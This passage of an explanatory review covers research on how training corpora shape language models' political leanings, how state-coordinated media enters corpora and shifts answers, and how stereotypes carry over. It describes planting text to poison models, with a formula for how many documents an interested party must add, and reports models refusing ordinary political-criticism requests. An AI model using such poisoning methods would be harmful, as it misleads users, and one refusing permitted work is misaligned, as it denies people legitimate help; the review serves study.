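The correlation of 0.88 also doesn't show whether the models reproduce their corpora's leanings or amplify them, because a model whose stances were all twice as strong as its corpus's would still have a correlation of 1. Ceron and colleagues stress that the correlation does not establish cause.

### Training text or public opinion?

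*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025) compared models with both survey respondents and training data, using 32 US Supreme Court cases. For each case, between 1,500 and 2,158 Americans had said whether they agreed with the Court. In one, the Court ruled that states could not ban religious gatherings during the Covid-19 pandemic, and 77.4% of Republicans agreed, compared with 29% of Democrats.

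The researchers searched five open corpora for documents with keywords from each case, and Llama 3 70B rated how strongly each document supported the ruling. They then collected 30 answers per case from each of eight post-trained models. The exact training corpus was available for only two of these, both versions of the first OLMo model, which were trained on an earlier version of Dolma. Their answers correlated with Dolma at 0.63 and 0.57, but not significantly with the surveyed public or with supporters of either party. A test for correlations that share data confirmed that both models were closer to Dolma than to the human groups.

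This comparison uses 32 cases instead of eight issues, so a model is less likely to match the text just by leaning one way throughout. A correlation of 0.63 means that the text accounts for only about 40% of the variation in the model's answers across cases. GPT-4o was also closer to the open corpora than to the public. OpenAI has not published its training text, but the similarity again suggests that large corpora resemble one another. Llama 3 70B had a correlation of 0.53 with a similar corpus and 0.48 with Democrats, a difference that could be due to chance. It had also rated the documents, so its own leanings may have affected both sides of the comparison.

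### Changing the text

A stronger test is to change the training text and see whether the model changes. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) did this with Wikipedia and Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI. They found 52,304 political articles with versions in both encyclopedias and fine-tuned separate copies of two Qwen3 models on each version. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model for a single pass over about 165 million tokens.

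They then tested how readily each copy accepted arguments from different users. Each copy gave its view on a Political Compass statement and debated it for five turns with a user played by another language model. The researchers assigned the user's politics separately from the side the user defended, so a left-wing user might oppose a tax rise because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user because it extends state power. A panel of language models judged whether the copy's final reply endorsed the user's argument without serious reservations. The panel's verdicts agreed closely with human labels on a sample of the replies.

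The table shows the percentage-point difference between how often a model endorsed left-wing users and how often it endorsed right-wing users, adjusted for factors such as the side they defended.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After Wikipedia | After Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +16.2 | +13.1 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | +14.3 | +8.6 | +0.1 |

Fine-tuning on Grokipedia removed the advantage of left-wing users in both models, leaving no difference distinguishable from zero. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia also narrowed the gap, so further training on any encyclopedia may account for some of the change. The fairest estimate of Grokipedia's effect is therefore the difference between the last two columns, about 14 points for the smaller model and 8.5 for the larger.

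The two encyclopedias differ in more than politics. According to *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), researchers have found that Grokipedia's articles are much longer and have poorer citations. An earlier comparison found that both encyclopedias mostly frame subjects in a left-leaning way, with Grokipedia modestly further right. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) finds that Grokipedia's biographies of Republican politicians are further right than Wikipedia's, while its biographies of Democrats have about the same slant on average. Length and weak citations seem unlikely to make a model more receptive to right-wing users, so political content is the most likely cause. A third version of the articles, as long as Grokipedia's and as neutral as Wikipedia's, would have settled this.

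Fine-tuning is also an imperfect stand-in for pretraining. Qwen3 had already been pretrained on a vast corpus and post-trained before it was fine-tuned on a concentrated set of political articles. The experiment shows that political text can shift a model's behaviour, but it cannot prove that Qwen3's original lean came from its pretraining corpus. Elbouanani and colleagues also measured whom the model agreed with, which may not change in the same way as the opinions it gives when nobody is arguing with it.

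### What a political questionnaire measures

Much of the evidence that models lean left comes from questionnaires, and researchers disagree about what the scores mean. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), the Political Compass positions of all seven models with more than a billion parameters shifted with the language, the wording of the instructions and the order of the options. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) adds that such questions do not reflect how people use chatbots. According to *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026), more recent research confirms the leftward tendency but finds that earlier tests overstated its size.

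Models' political answers also depend on how the person asking is described. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the 500 Pew questions that most divide the parties. When the asker was not described, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans on 70% to 77% of the questions. When the question began with the words "As a conservative Republican", the share fell to between 14% and 43%. Introducing the asker as a progressive Democrat raised it only to between 85% and 93%.

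Törnberg and Schimmel argue that models infer that a bare questionnaire comes from an academic researcher and adapt their answers to what such a person would want. When they asked models what the asker wanted to hear, the models chose the option most associated with Democrats 75% of the time, even when the asker hadn't been introduced. A single score is therefore a poor guide to how a model will answer a conservative user, but these results don't rule out an underlying lean. A model that leaned left and also deferred to whoever was asking would produce much the same results, since it would have little room to move further left.

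Elbouanani and colleagues found evidence that deference is not the whole explanation. They reconstructed old debates from Debate.org and gave a model both sides in one conversation. The model favoured the left-wing participant in 61.3% of comparisons that included one, and the right-wing participant in 32.7%. The debaters chose their own topics and arguments, so the quality of argument may have differed. But the gap also appeared with simulated users when the researchers held the position fixed.

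A model's political lean can change direction with the task. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) tested models by having them summarise equal numbers of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news articles. About two thirds of the largest Gemma 3 model's output leaned right, while the smaller Qwen2.5 models produced the most left-leaning text. A model may therefore give liberal answers to a questionnaire and still give more weight to conservative articles in a summary.

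### Before or after post-training?

Base models are especially hard to question because they continue text and do not reliably answer. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), an OLMo base model answered "no" to all 1,222 questions. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring how well base models predict political text, which is much closer to their pretraining task. This measure reflects what a model has learned and can express, but not what an assistant would assert.

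Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, argue that post-training creates one kind of political bias, favouritism between countries. They compared seven base models with their chat versions on invented incidents, such as one country shooting down another's military aircraft, and measured which country's actions each model rated as more justified. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 base model, trained mainly on Chinese text, showed no significant preference for China, but its chat version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1.

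In six of the seven families, post-training moved the model in the direction associated with its maker's country, but with so few families, that count could be due to chance. Bladon and Bent also accept that base models may have biases that a forced choice between two answers does not reveal. Their result concerns incidents between countries and may not apply to taxes, welfare, or government-scripted news.

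Ceron and colleagues found a weak leftward lean in base models. OLMo 3's and Falcon 2's base models had no significant stance on two of the eight issues, and Pythia had none on four. The two studies are compatible if pretraining gives models a mild and unreliable lean that post-training strengthens or redirects. OLMo 3's SFT examples would strengthen it, since they include six left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. Developers choose those examples, so they could choose others, such as ones meant to teach even-handed answers.

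### Is a corpus that leans biased?

If the training corpus is the baseline, a model is biased only if its output departs from the corpus. That might happen at a low sampling temperature: 64% of the documents in Dolma 3 with a political leaning lean left, and left-leaning text could become nearly all of the model's political output.

The corpora do appear biased when compared with a population. Xu and colleagues found that the corpora's political leanings resembled one another but differed from those of the Americans in the survey. The choice of population is open to dispute, however, because Ceron and colleagues' classifier defined left and right by American parties, while the corpora include writing from many countries where the political centre lies elsewhere. Santurkar and colleagues also note that exactly matching American opinion may be undesirable, and Ceron and colleagues point out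 that giving equal room to every view would mean including apologies for Nazism.

Only some political questions have correct answers. One is whether human activity is warming the climate. Americans divide by party over it, and a model that answers correctly may look left-leaning on a questionnaire. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* cites work by Fulay and colleagues, who found that training models to be truthful made the larger ones lean further left. Part of a measured lean may therefore reflect accuracy. The examples of truthful answers used in training may also have been slanted, and the result alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

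A common reply to the charge of bias is that the lean may simply reflect who writes online. Of the 94 news sites, 74 lean left before any developer selects a page, which supports this. Filtering also seems to have had little effect on the direction of the lean, since corpora that different teams built by different methods agree closely. This is a fair defence against accusations that developers slanted the text on purpose, but it doesn't make the text representative of voters, and the corpora still share a bias.

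## What happens when an interested party writes much of the text?

The leftward lean of English corpora comes from many writers and news sites making their own choices. By contrast, a government that controls its country's press can have hundreds of newspapers print one message and stop people from publishing the opposite. Such text is consistent, frequent and seldom contradicted, and false rules survived in controlled experiments under those conditions. If next-token prediction passes on any interested party's slant, it should pass on that government's.

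Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in six studies, published in *Nature* as *State media control influences large language models*. Five concern China, and the sixth compares 37 other countries. In the paper, *state-coordinated media* means news text that a government scripts or curates.

### Finding official text in a corpus

The first study began with two collections of Chinese news. One holds 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that an earlier project had traced to central government scripts. Both commercial and Communist Party papers had printed them. The other holds 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought through approved news. The researchers then searched for the same wording in the roughly 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus.

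Waight and colleagues used a program to list every run of five consecutive words in each document and compare the lists. Two documents score 0 if they share no runs and 1 if they have the same runs in the same proportions. A score of 0.2 or more counted as a match. Two assistants read a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One saw signs of copying in 85.6% of them, and the other in 94.8%.

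About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese text, matched official wording. Pages from the Chinese Wikipedia site make up 0.04%, a ratio of 41 to 1. That comparison is uneven because it counts official wording on any website but Wikipedia's text only on Wikipedia's own pages. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's wording everywhere, the ratio fell to about 12 to 1.

The overall percentage matters less than the percentage on subjects the government cares about. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, between 3.28% and 23.98% matched, depending on which leader or institution they named. Documents about football and the weather matched at roughly the overall rate.

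Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known Chinese government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotech company's site, a machine manufacturer's site and a site for reading fiction. Most matching documents share only some passages with an official article. Waight and colleagues think the most common cause is standard official wording that spreads across the Chinese internet, followed by direct reprints. A match therefore doesn't prove that the state wrote a page, since a critic's page that quoted an official article at length would also match.

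This spread makes it harder for a model to discount the source. In the experiments on source reliability, the model had a name or a marker to learn from. Official prose on a machine manufacturer's website no longer has its most obvious label, although its style may still identify the source.

### Counting state media by website

Counting only pages from the outlets' own websites gives a lower figure. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) matched the web addresses of state media outlets against FineWeb, a family of open training corpora, and found 118 million articles. Only 0.2% of the Chinese pages came from these sites. This is closer to the earlier study's result than it looks, since 12% of 1.64% is also about 0.2%, but the two studies used different corpora and lists of sites.

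In languages with less text online, the share can be much larger. The last column of the table is the product of the first two.

| Language | Pages from state media | Part of those from government-controlled outlets | Controlled outlets' share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
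| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |

The distinction in the second column matters because a large share of state media in a corpus does not by itself mean a large share of government messaging. Norwegian state media, for example, are public broadcasters with editorial independence.

In English, controlled outlets supplied 39% of the state media pages that web crawls collected in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Over the same period, state media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages, so controlled outlets went from about 0.14% of all English pages to about 0.18%. Li, Haider and colleagues attribute the latest jump mainly to independent publishers, which have begun to block web crawlers. Part of the increase also comes from applying the 2025 labels to every year, because the American government's foreign broadcasters, such as Voice of America, are newly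 classified as controlled under those labels. With the 2022 labels, the rise is from 33% to 82%.

### What censorship takes out

Matching can find only the text that a government adds to a corpus. Censorship also changes the corpus by preventing critics from writing, and nobody can count the missing documents.

Suppose 100 documents discuss a leader, and 24 are official praise, 40 are neutral and 36 are critical. Of the 60 that take a side, 40% are favourable. If censors remove 30 of the critical documents, the favourable share rises to 24 out of 30, or 80%, even though the government has written nothing new. A model that matches the frequencies in its training text would reproduce the new balance.

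*TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual language model, raises concerns about this effect in Russian. It reports that most Russian-language web content originates in Russia, where the law suppresses contradiction of official narratives on some subjects. The agreement on those subjects comes from the law and not from a consensus among writers, but the training objective treats the two alike.

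### Official phrases in commercial models

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training corpora, so Waight and colleagues used their second study to look for traces of official text in the companies' models. A language model can sometimes complete a passage from its training text almost word for word, especially if the passage occurred many times. The researchers used a statistical method to pick the 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished state-coordinated text from the rest of CulturaX, and 1,000 phrases typical of the rest.

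They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase at temperature 0 and compared its continuation with the real ending. A phrase counted as memorised if fewer than about 40% of the characters had to change to turn one into the other. Five GPT and Claude models from 2024 or earlier completed between 3% and almost 10% of the official phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary web phrases.

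The researchers chose the phrases that models were most likely to have memorized, so these percentages don't measure how much of the official text a model remembers. Many of the phrases are also political slogans, which a model could have learned from a school essay as easily as from a newspaper. But the finding held for 30-word phrases and for short passages picked at random from heavily reprinted articles, and slogans are a less likely explanation for those results. Whatever the source, the test shows that the models store official wording, but it doesn't show what they will assert.

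Waight and colleagues have since repeated several of their studies on newer models and put the results on a companion website. The newer models complete official phrases far more often, but part of the increase may come from changes in the test. According to *Memorization Evidence*, one of the site's pages, the newer models could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64 and were told to continue the text without comment. A program then searched each answer for the stretch that best matched the real ending, so longer answers had more chances to contain a close match.

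### Training a model on scripted news

The third study used continued pretraining to test cause and effect. The researchers chose the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 because it had been trained on very little Chinese text. They trained separate copies on three kinds of Chinese document: scripted news, other news from state-controlled media on similar subjects and dates, and general web pages from CulturaX. They saved a checkpoint every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000, and then trained each checkpoint on the same English instructions so that it could answer questions.

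GPT-4o compared each checkpoint's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama 2 model that had received only the instruction training. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the new model's answer was more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but by less. The table summarises answers to one question, in translation.

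| Extra training text (64,000 documents) | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| General web pages | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party |
| Other state-controlled news | No, it is a hybrid |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy that reflects "people's democracy" |

The 80% figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much, so a slight change of tone on most questions could produce it. The table shows that some changes were much larger. The general web pages moved the model's answers in the government's favour even though they included no documents that matched official text, so some of the slant in Chinese text doesn't come from the scripts.

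It isn't clear from the experiment why scripted news had more effect than other state-controlled news. Scripted news has more uniform wording, which should make it easier to learn, but it may also praise the government more.

One of the journal's referees objected that commercial models learn from a vast mixture of official, neutral and hostile text, whereas this small model was trained almost entirely on propaganda. Waight and colleagues replied that two of their three corpora were not scripted propaganda and that official text is far from rare on sensitive subjects. But they accept the main point and describe the experiment as showing a plausible mechanism. They add that the official text came late in the model's training, which probably exaggerated the effect. Repeating the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1 supported the original result.

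### The same question in two languages

Training on scripted Chinese news changed answers in Chinese most, followed by answers in languages that share written characters with it, such as Japanese, and then answers in English. This suggested a way to test commercial models without access to their training data. If a model draws more on Chinese text when the question is in Chinese, the same question should produce a more favourable answer in Chinese than in English.

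In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, one to a Chinese prompt and one to its English equivalent. The researchers translated the answers into the same language so that the assistants could not tell which was which. For questions about China, the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, they did so 52.8% of the time, about what guessing would give.

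The researchers then used language models as judges for a larger set of questions. Answers to Chinese prompts were more favourable to China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus, 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. This share grew with model size, as we would expect if larger models fit the corpus more closely. In several models, Chinese prompts also produced more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea.

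The fifth study used real questions that people had put to ChatGPT or posted on two Chinese question-and-answer sites, and found the same pattern. In the sample of political conversations with ChatGPT, half the requests were for finished text, such as a school essay or a document for work. A slant in the answer could therefore reach readers who never used the chatbot.

The language test can detect a gap between a model's answers in Chinese and English, but it cannot by itself show that state text caused the gap. Suppose that state text always describes a leader favourably and that independent writers do so 40% of the time in both languages. If state text makes up 24% of the Chinese documents and none of the English ones, a model that matches these frequencies will be favourable 40% of the time in English and 54% in Chinese (0.24 + 0.76 × 0.4). The gap would be the same if there were no state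 text and Chinese writers were favourable 54% of the time for their own reasons.

Waight and colleagues recognise this difficulty, which is why they combine the language test with the training experiment. The language gap still cannot show which answer is closer to the truth, because English text about China has its own slant. Post-training could also contribute to the gap if developers do most of it in English and its effects carry over only partly to Chinese.

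The results also seem to conflict with those of Bladon and Bent, who found that a base model trained mainly on Chinese text did not favour China in invented international incidents. The two findings may be compatible, because official scripts contain a lot about leaders and institutions but cannot cover invented incidents, so a model would have to generalise from those topics to the incidents.

The language gap persists in newer models. The companion site's *Model Audit* reran the study on nine, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and every one gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese. A panel of six models judged the answers. Unlike the original study, the audit left out questions that a model refused to answer in either language, which removed more than a fifth of Gemini 3.1 Pro's questions.

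### Thirty-seven countries

If state control of the press causes the gap, the gap should appear wherever that control is strong. The sixth study looked at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, so that one government's media would have a large influence on the text in that language. Waight and colleagues asked two GPT and two Claude models about each country's leaders, institutions and political system, in English and in the national language. They compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, which Reporters Without Borders compiles.

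The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in the national language was the more favourable of the two. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the national language were slightly less favourable. The researchers suggest that competing news outlets may produce more negative coverage.

This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom also differ from the others in wealth and in the amount of text online. The pattern was absent when the questions concerned the United States or China instead of the speakers' own country, so the models were not just more positive in certain languages. It mostly held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the language of comparison, but it was much weaker for questions about individual leaders, especially with Claude, which tended to avoid judging political figures.

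In the rerun on newer models, the correlation between press freedom and favourability in the national language was −0.89 across 38 countries. The added country is China, which *Cross-National Audit* plots as a reference point from a separate set of questions. The countries therefore lie close to a straight line, though the line may not be steep. An extreme case such as China can strengthen the correlation.

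Waight and colleagues state two main limits. Their collections capture only part of the text that a state influences, and nobody can compare a commercial model with an otherwise identical one trained without state media. They think no single study is decisive, but that state control of training text best explains the results of all six. That is a reasonable reading, though the evidence that such text can change a model's answers is stronger than the evidence for how much of the gap in any commercial model it explains.

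### When the developer answers to a government

A government can also influence a model through the company that makes it. Chinese developers work under Chinese regulation, and a slant they introduce on purpose can appear whatever language the question is in. Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, with GPT-4o and found that DeepSeek-R1's answers were more favourable to China for 99% of their questions, in English as well as Chinese.

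A model of this kind can pass the language test and still be more slanted than models that fail it. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answer was more favourable than its English one in only 59% of comparisons, because its English answers already described China's political system in the government's terms. The companion site's *Cross-Model Audit* therefore compares models with one another, using a Bradley–Terry scale, which gives each model a strength. The odds that one model's answer is more favourable than another's equal the ratio of their strengths, so a model with a strength of 3 would give the more favourable answer in three out of four comparisons with a model with a strength of 1. DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds were about 40 times those of the average model.

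The uniform slant is consistent with deliberate control by a developer but doesn't prove it, because a Chinese company's corpus may contain more official text. Control also doesn't produce praise for China on every measure. *Asymmetric propagation of positive misinformation and foreign influence audits* (2025) reports that DeepSeek favoured Western leaders, although it rated Xi Jinping higher than other models did.

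The problem is easier to see in false claims than in tone. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested five Chinese models on ten false claims from media with ties to the Chinese state. The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models* reports that the models repeated the claims or failed to correct them 60% of the time.

Restrictions on speech can affect American models in another way. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, describes tests by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews decisions by Meta. Its researchers, working from Australia, asked ten models to write political criticism, such as protest flyers. The models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of the same requests about freer countries, though two of the ten refused none.

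Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write any of the five flyers about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump. When Gemini 3 Pro refused requests about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, it nearly always cited laws against insulting the monarch in its reasoning. This looks like caution from post-training combined with knowledge of foreign law. A model could refuse for these reasons without having learned a favourable view of the king, and may describe him quite critically if asked a factual question.

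### Chatbots that search the web

Chatbots can also draw on official text after training, through web search. *AI Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the American policy institute FDD, argues that search steers chatbots towards state media because state outlets are free, while many Western newspapers charge for access or block AI companies. In an experiment on territorial disputes, Li, Haider and colleagues found that giving a model one country's state media moved its answers towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest for articles in English, which governments write for foreign readers.

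Chatbots handle one kind of foreign influence fairly well. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard. They wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread and that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot pointed out the error.

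On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR compared the tools by how often they failed to challenge a false story in any way, and the chatbots did better than ordinary search engines on that measure. The AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than the search engines, but they also challenged the false stories in most cases.

Results looked worse two years earlier, when ten chatbots in a NewsGuard test repeated Russian falsehoods in about a third of their answers (Sankaran, 2024, *Top AI chatbots are beginning to spew Russian propaganda, report warns*). But some of those prompts openly asked for disinformation, so comparing the two tests does not reliably measure progress.

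The NPR result and the *Nature* studies can both be right because they test different things. The false stories were recent, so a chatbot's training data probably contained little or nothing about many of them, and with web search it could find reports that contradicted them. A journalist can also check a claim about who shelled a monastery, whereas a chatbot can describe China as a people's democracy without stating any single fact that a checker would mark as false.

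The studies also used different measures, as NPR checked whether an answer rejected a false claim, whereas Waight and colleagues asked which of two answers was more favourable. A chatbot could reject every false story in both languages and still write more warmly about the government in one of them. Doing well on the NPR test is therefore good evidence that a chatbot rejects fabricated news, but poor evidence about the slant it absorbed from its corpus.

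### Writing text for models to learn

Waight and colleagues believe the influence they found was mostly unintended, since the Chinese government wrote its scripts for people. Now that the effect is known, governments and other interested parties have a reason to produce text for models too.

The amount they would need depends on how much text already exists on a subject. If a corpus has N documents about it, an author who wants to supply a share s of the total must add

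n = sN/(1 − s).

To supply a quarter of the text about a subject, an interested party must add a third as many documents as already exist. That means 100,000 new documents for a famous leader already covered by 300,000, but only 20 for an obscure company or minor official covered by 60.

Developers remove duplicate pages, which makes simple copying less useful, but some duplicates remain. FineWeb removes duplicates within each web crawl but not across crawls, so an article that stays online can count several times. Li, Haider and colleagues found that removing duplicates across all crawls would cut their 118 million state media articles to 58 million. A writer can also use a language model to produce many versions of one message, which would be harder to detect than copies.

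Some interested parties already publish on a large scale. Sankaran reports that by 2024 NewsGuard had identified more than 150 websites that posed as local news outlets and spread Russian propaganda. NPR adds that at least one pro-Kremlin site has used generative AI to increase its output. These publishers may be writing mainly for human readers or search engines, but their pages can still enter a training corpus.

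### Health ministries and companies

The mechanism does not depend on politics. Waight and colleagues tested it with childhood vaccine schedules, which health ministries publish in fixed wording and many websites repeat. Countries recommend different ages for the same dose. The researchers collected 1,128 recommendations from 59 countries and asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, in each country's main language, at what age a child should receive each dose. The questions did not name the country, so only the language indicated which country was meant.

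The models most often gave the American schedule, whatever the language. Even when the local recommendation differed, they gave the American age between 50.8% and 68.8% of the time. They gave the local schedule more often when a language's speakers were concentrated in one country. GPT-4o gave the official local age an estimated 8% of the time if a country had 60% of its language's speakers, and an estimated 16.8% if it had 98%.

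Local text thus has a small effect in the predicted direction, but the country whose recommendations dominate the corpus has a larger one. A parent who asks in Korean may receive an answer that is correct for a parent in the United States. This can happen without anyone having an interest in misleading the parent, and each schedule is correct in its own country.

Health ministries are still public bodies, so this case is weak evidence about advertisers. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* provides the closest evidence on advertisers. In that study, planted text changed a model's preference between products, and post-training did not undo the change. But experimenters planted that text, whereas a real advertising campaign would have to compete with reviews and get past the developer's filters.

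Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence a model most when it produces a large share of the text on a subject, words it consistently, and writes in a language with little other text and few speakers elsewhere. A company can easily meet the first two conditions for its own product, especially a new one that nobody has reviewed. It seldom meets the third, and it cannot stop customers from complaining in public. Its influence should therefore be greatest before independent reviews appear, and should weaken as they accumulate in later corpora.

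## Are stereotypes copied, softened or exaggerated?

Stereotypes about nurses are shared by many writers, and no single company or ministry writes most of the text about nurses. A model that matches the frequencies in its training text should copy these stereotypes. Testing this requires comparable measures of the stereotypes in the model and in the corpus, but many studies measure only the model.

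### Measuring a stereotype

Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*, used a common test built on sentences such as "[pronoun] is a nurse". Suppose a model gives "she" a probability of 60% in that sentence and "he" 20%. Text may simply contain more of one pronoun than the other, so the test also measures both pronouns with the occupation hidden. Say these baseline figures are 25% for "she" and 50% for "he". The score is then

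log(0.60/0.25) − log(0.20/0.50) = 1.79.

The word "nurse" raises the odds of "she" against "he" sixfold, from 1:2 to 3:1, which gives a score of 1.79, the natural logarithm of six. A score of zero would mean that the occupation made no difference.

CrowS-Pairs, a widely used benchmark, has 1,508 pairs of sentences covering nine kinds of bias, including race, religion and disability. In each pair, one sentence expresses a stereotype and the other a less stereotypical view. Kabir, Tahsin and Ananiadou (2025), in *From n-gram to Attention*, calculate the share of pairs in which a model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, and treat 0.5 as neutral.

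Neither test compares the model with its corpus or with the world. The pronoun test treats a model as neutral if the occupation makes no difference, and CrowS-Pairs treats it as neutral if it prefers the stereotyped sentence in half the pairs. Other measures treat an even split between men and women as neutral, which can mislead. When Thaler and colleagues counted gendered words near occupations in the Dolma corpus, text about healthcare support was within about one point of an even split, although women do most of this work in the United States. Text about construction was 37 points from an even split, towards men. By that standard, the healthcare text looks almost unbiased even though it greatly understates the share of women.

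### Where the word "amplification" comes from

The term "amplification" comes from research on image labelling. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained programs to label photographs with an activity and the person doing it. Women were 66% of the people cooking in the training photographs but 84% in the labels the program gave to new ones. For each activity, the researchers measured how much the share of the gender more common in training increased from the training data to the output. For cooking, the increase was 18 percentage points.

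Average amplification across the 212 activities was 5 points, rising to 7.2 points where one gender had at least 70% of the training examples. Fewer than half the activities showed any amplification. The comparison also assumes that the new photographs had the same mix of people as the old ones. The amplification probably arises partly because a labelling program must choose one label per photograph, which favours the more common answer in doubtful cases, much as a low sampling temperature does in a language model.

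This subtraction differs from the one in Thaler and colleagues' study, which measured the change in women's share of every occupation, whichever gender was more common. Women were the majority in only 28 of the 220 occupations in its sample of Dolma, with homemakers the highest at 84.8%. The base model lowered women's share in every occupation. By the measure from image labelling, it therefore exaggerated the stereotype that builders are men but softened the stereotype that homemakers are women. The average change of −8.5 points shows that men became more common in the output, but not that every stereotype became stronger.

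### Disease mentions and disease rates

In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) compared models with both their training corpus and real disease rates. They searched The Pile, an open corpus, for the names of 89 diseases and counted how often words for six racial or ethnic groups and three gender groups appeared within 250 tokens of each name. For 15 of the diseases, they also found official US rates for men and women and for at least five of the six racial or ethnic groups.

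To test a model, the researchers filled in ten templates such as "[disease] patients are usually [group] in America" and ranked the groups by the model's average score. The main tests used the Pythia and Mamba models, which learned only from The Pile. They compared rankings with *Kendall's tau*, which is the number of pairs of groups that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Five groups make ten pairs, so two rankings that agree on seven of them have a tau of (7 − 3)/10, or 0.4. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

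Mentions in the corpus poorly reflected real disease rates. White people were mentioned most often for 87 of the 89 diseases. Indigenous people ranked second from last for 86, although they often have the highest real rates.

The models' rankings had almost no correlation with real disease rates at any model size, for race or for gender. They usually correlated better with the mentions in The Pile, especially for gender. The models therefore did not correct the corpus's bias, but the evidence that they copied it is also weak. They often ranked a different racial group first than the one with the most mentions, and larger models generally followed the corpus's gender pattern less closely. The match was no closer for diseases with more mentions.

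The poor match with the corpus may be due more to flaws in the counts than to the models. A text can mention a group near a disease without claiming that the group suffers from it, and "white" also appears in phrases such as "white blood cells". The researchers tried software that could separate these uses but found it too slow for a corpus of this size. One group leads the counts for 87 of 89 diseases, probably because the word for it is common. The comparison with real rates doesn't depend on these counts, so it is more reliable, though it covers only 15 diseases.

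Chen and colleagues also tested models trained on other text, including Llama 2 and Llama 3, and none had a tau above 0.35 with the real rates. The group a model associated most strongly with a disease depended far more on the language of the templates than on the disease. The table shows the number of diseases, out of 89, that Llama 2 70B associated most strongly with each group before post-training.

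| Language of the templates | Black people first | White people first |
|---|---|---|
| English | 70 | 19 |
| Spanish | 89 | 0 |
| Chinese | 0 | 89 |
| French | 0 | 89 |

All the templates concern patients in America, so facts about disease could not explain the reversal. A more likely cause is the wording of the translated sentences or how common the group's name is in each language.

Post-training probably shifted Llama 2 70B towards women in general and did not teach it which diseases affect them more. On the English templates, tau rose from −0.47 in the base model to −0.07 in the chat version. With only men and women to compare, each disease is either right or wrong, so these scores mean 4 and 7 correct diseases out of 15. But the chat version also put women first for 70 of the 89 diseases in English, up from 53, and the base model scored the same −0.07 on the French templates, where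 it put women first for every disease.

### Model size, architecture and the age of the text

If larger models fit their corpus more closely, they should pick up more of its stereotypes. Ali and colleagues tested this with BERT, an older model that learns to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. They trained four sizes, from 11 to 110 million parameters, on Wikipedia, on text scraped from the web, and on a mixture of the two.

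As the models got larger, gender stereotyping on the pronoun test above rose slightly in those trained on Wikipedia and seemed to fall in those trained on web text. In a second test, the models completed sentences about roughly 50 groups, such as Muslims and elderly people, and a classifier rated how negative the completions were. Larger models produced more negative completions, and the models trained on web text produced the most negative ones, including "Muslim people are dangerous".

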